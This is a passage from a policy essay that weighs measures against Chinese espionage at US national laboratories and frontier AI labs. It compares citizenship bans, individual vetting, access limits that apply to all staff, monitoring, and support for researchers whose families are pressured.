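### Excluding Chinese citizens

The most developed proposals for exclusion concern the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked the department to bar Chinese nationals from all of them, in a letter published by Senator Tom Cotton (*Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses the laboratories to speed up American AI. In June Cotton and Senator Mike Lee (2026) wrote again, citing the department's figures for fiscal year 2025, which included about 2,100 Chinese nationals in formal employment and 1,300 on long research assignments.

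Lee and Cotton introduced the GATE Act in March 2025 and say Democrats are blocking it in committee. A House version followed in August 2026. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026), it would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from every national laboratory and revoke the access of those already there. The energy secretary could grant a waiver if the benefits outweighed the risks.

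The senators give three reasons why vetting is not enough. So many Chinese nationals apply that the department's counterintelligence staff can't check them all properly, China conceals people's links to the party, and scientists with no such links "can be compelled in one way or another" to reveal what they know. The last reason is the most serious because it applies to people who have done nothing wrong. A background check covers only a scientist's past, so it can't reveal whether an officer will later visit her parents, or what she will do when her parents call. Someone who accepts this argument can therefore favour exclusion without doubting any scientist's loyalty.

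A citizenship rule is also easy to apply, and it leaves most Chinese Americans alone. The South China Morning Post's *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears* reports that Paul Dabbar, a former energy official, recommended a default ban to a Senate committee and suggested waivers for scientists whom nobody can replace. Congress has already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the three nuclear weapons laboratories unless an official certifies to Congress that a visit serves the national interest. Anyone who thinks the most capable AI models will matter as much as nuclear weapons could reasonably want the same caution about the people who build them.

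The senators want to prevent coercion, but their rule restricts access by citizenship rather than by where a researcher's family lives. If Mei Zhao has become an American citizen, the rule would not apply to her, although the police could visit her parents in Hangzhou as easily as before. Her colleague with a Chinese passport would lose his access even though his whole family is in Vancouver. To cover people like Zhao, the government would also have to exclude American citizens with relatives in China, and the policy would then fall mainly on Chinese Americans.

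Supporters can fairly reply that citizenship still matters, because Chinese officials can more easily detain a Chinese citizen who flies home, and China's intelligence law formally applies to her. But this supports advice about travel at least as well as dismissal. The senators also write of "Chinese nationals who will turn everything they know over to the CCP", as if all of them would, and they name no laboratory scientist whom China has coerced. Exclusion also deprives the laboratories of the excluded scientists' work.

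### Vetting people one by one

The Department of Energy's current rules are an example of careful vetting. Under its March 2026 order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, laboratory staff who want to bring in a Chinese citizen must first check whether the work falls in a restricted field. If it does, the head of the local field office must agree to proceed, someone must explain how the visit benefits the United States, and counterintelligence officers must carry out extra vetting before an under secretary decides. The review is lighter for work outside those fields, but officials still check government records before the person starts. Approval lasts at most two years.

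The department treats the same person differently depending on the subject, whereas the proposed ban would apply whatever the subject. Many visitors must also certify that the statements on their CV or an equivalent form are material to the department's decision. Tao's conviction failed on the question of materiality. The order exempts anyone who also holds American citizenship, which leaves the same gap as the senators' proposal.

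Although a company can't search intelligence files, it can compare an applicant's CV with her publications, which is how NIH staff found about half of their cases. It can also ask her about foreign posts, grants and companies. Asking about relatives is much less useful because nearly everyone who grew up in China has family there, and so is checking against lists of talent programs, because the programs keep changing their names.

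Google and OpenAI tightened screening of new and existing staff in 2024, according to a Financial Times report cited in CTech's *Tech titans tighten security as Chinese espionage escalates*. CTech also describes software from Strider Technologies that can flag an employee for closer checks on family members, financial ties and travel. The Gladstone report recommends intrusive vetting at every frontier lab. A lab that ran such checks only on people with Chinese names would risk a discrimination claim and would miss most of the other people China recruits. Even good screening flags far more innocent people than spies.

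Screening by nationality can also slow work that has little to do with secrets. In early 2026, Democrats in Congress objected to new limits on foreign researchers at NIST, the federal institute for measurement and standards. WIRED's *Major government research lab appears to be squeezing out foreign scientists* cites a local report that foreign graduate students and postdocs would get at most three years there, although many need five to seven to finish.

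### Limits that apply to everyone

A lab can instead limit each secret to the people who need it, regardless of where they were born. If Ding's lawyers were even roughly right about how many people could open the files he took, Google could have made the theft much harder by restricting access, without knowing anything about him.

Limiting how many people know a secret can greatly reduce the risk. At the most pessimistic rate considered earlier, a team of 300 has a 26% chance of including a compromised person in a given year. If only 50 people know the secret, the chance falls to about 5%. Foreign officials might then concentrate on those 50, but even if that tripled the risk for each of them, the chance would be about 14%. Cutting access from 300 people to 50 reduces the expected number of cases by 83% if each person's risk stays the same, and by half if it triples. Excluding everyone who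 studied in China would reduce the expected number by 60% in the earlier example, where they accounted for six of every ten compromised workers.

Labs have begun to restrict employees' access to model weights and sensitive projects. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people must authorise access to the weights of its most capable models, and that it limits how quickly data can leave the systems that store them. The speed limit is effective because the files are so large. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to copy. Algorithmic secrets need a different kind of limit. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had started to restrict which employees could work on certain projects and discuss them in shared offices.

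Rules that apply regardless of origin also cover people whom a ban on Chinese citizens would miss, such as Anthony Levandowski and the former CIA officer Kevin Mallory. Such rules are easier to defend in court, and because they single nobody out, staff may be more willing to report a threat.

Applying the same access limits to all staff slows research, because researchers get ideas from hearing what failed on other teams. A lab that divides its work into 50-person groups will lose some of those ideas, though nobody has published a measurement of that loss at a frontier lab. Someone who thinks the risk lies mainly with a few hundred people could fairly object to slowing the work of thousands of others. The limits also leave the 50 people in each group, some of whom may have parents in China, as exposed as before.

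Monitoring is a second line of defence against those insiders. It works best when it focuses on conduct, such as large uploads, odd document conversions or the use of a badge at the office while its owner is in Beijing. It would also have to work much faster than it did at Google, which first noticed an upload by Ding about nineteen months after he began uploading files.

### Help for staff under pressure

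If an officer has just visited Zhao's parents, she needs someone to tell. A lab could give her a contact outside her own chain of managers and a lawyer who represents her at the lab's expense. It can also promise that she won't lose her job, pay or visa sponsorship for reporting a threat. Sponsorship matters a great deal to some staff, because a worker on a standard skilled-worker visa who loses her job usually has only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. The lab shouldn't promise that her access will never change, since someone facing a serious threat may need to step away from the most sensitive work for a while.

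A researcher with family in Hangzhou may still prefer to say nothing to the FBI, in case word gets back there. A lab could let her decide how much to pass on, at least when nobody has yet asked her for secrets. The FBI would learn more than if she had kept quiet, though less than it wanted to know.

Travel advice costs little and should go to everyone with family in a country that uses exit bans. Before a trip, a lab can warn staff about the Chinese exit rules in force since September 2026, lend them a blank laptop and agree on check-in times. It could also pay for parents to meet a researcher in Singapore, so that the researcher doesn't have to enter China, as long as Chinese officials let the parents leave.

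Labs can help employees bring their parents to the United States, where Chinese police would find it much harder to threaten them, but the process is slow. Only citizens can sponsor their parents, so many employees must first get a green card, which Chinese applicants often wait years for, and then usually wait five more years to apply for citizenship. A lab can pay the legal fees and start the process early. The government could do more by shortening the wait for people with access to sensitive work, although a faster route for them would also help Beijing identify whom to watch. Even then, many parents won't want to leave their friends and doctors, and other relatives, such as siblings or grandparents, will often stay in China.
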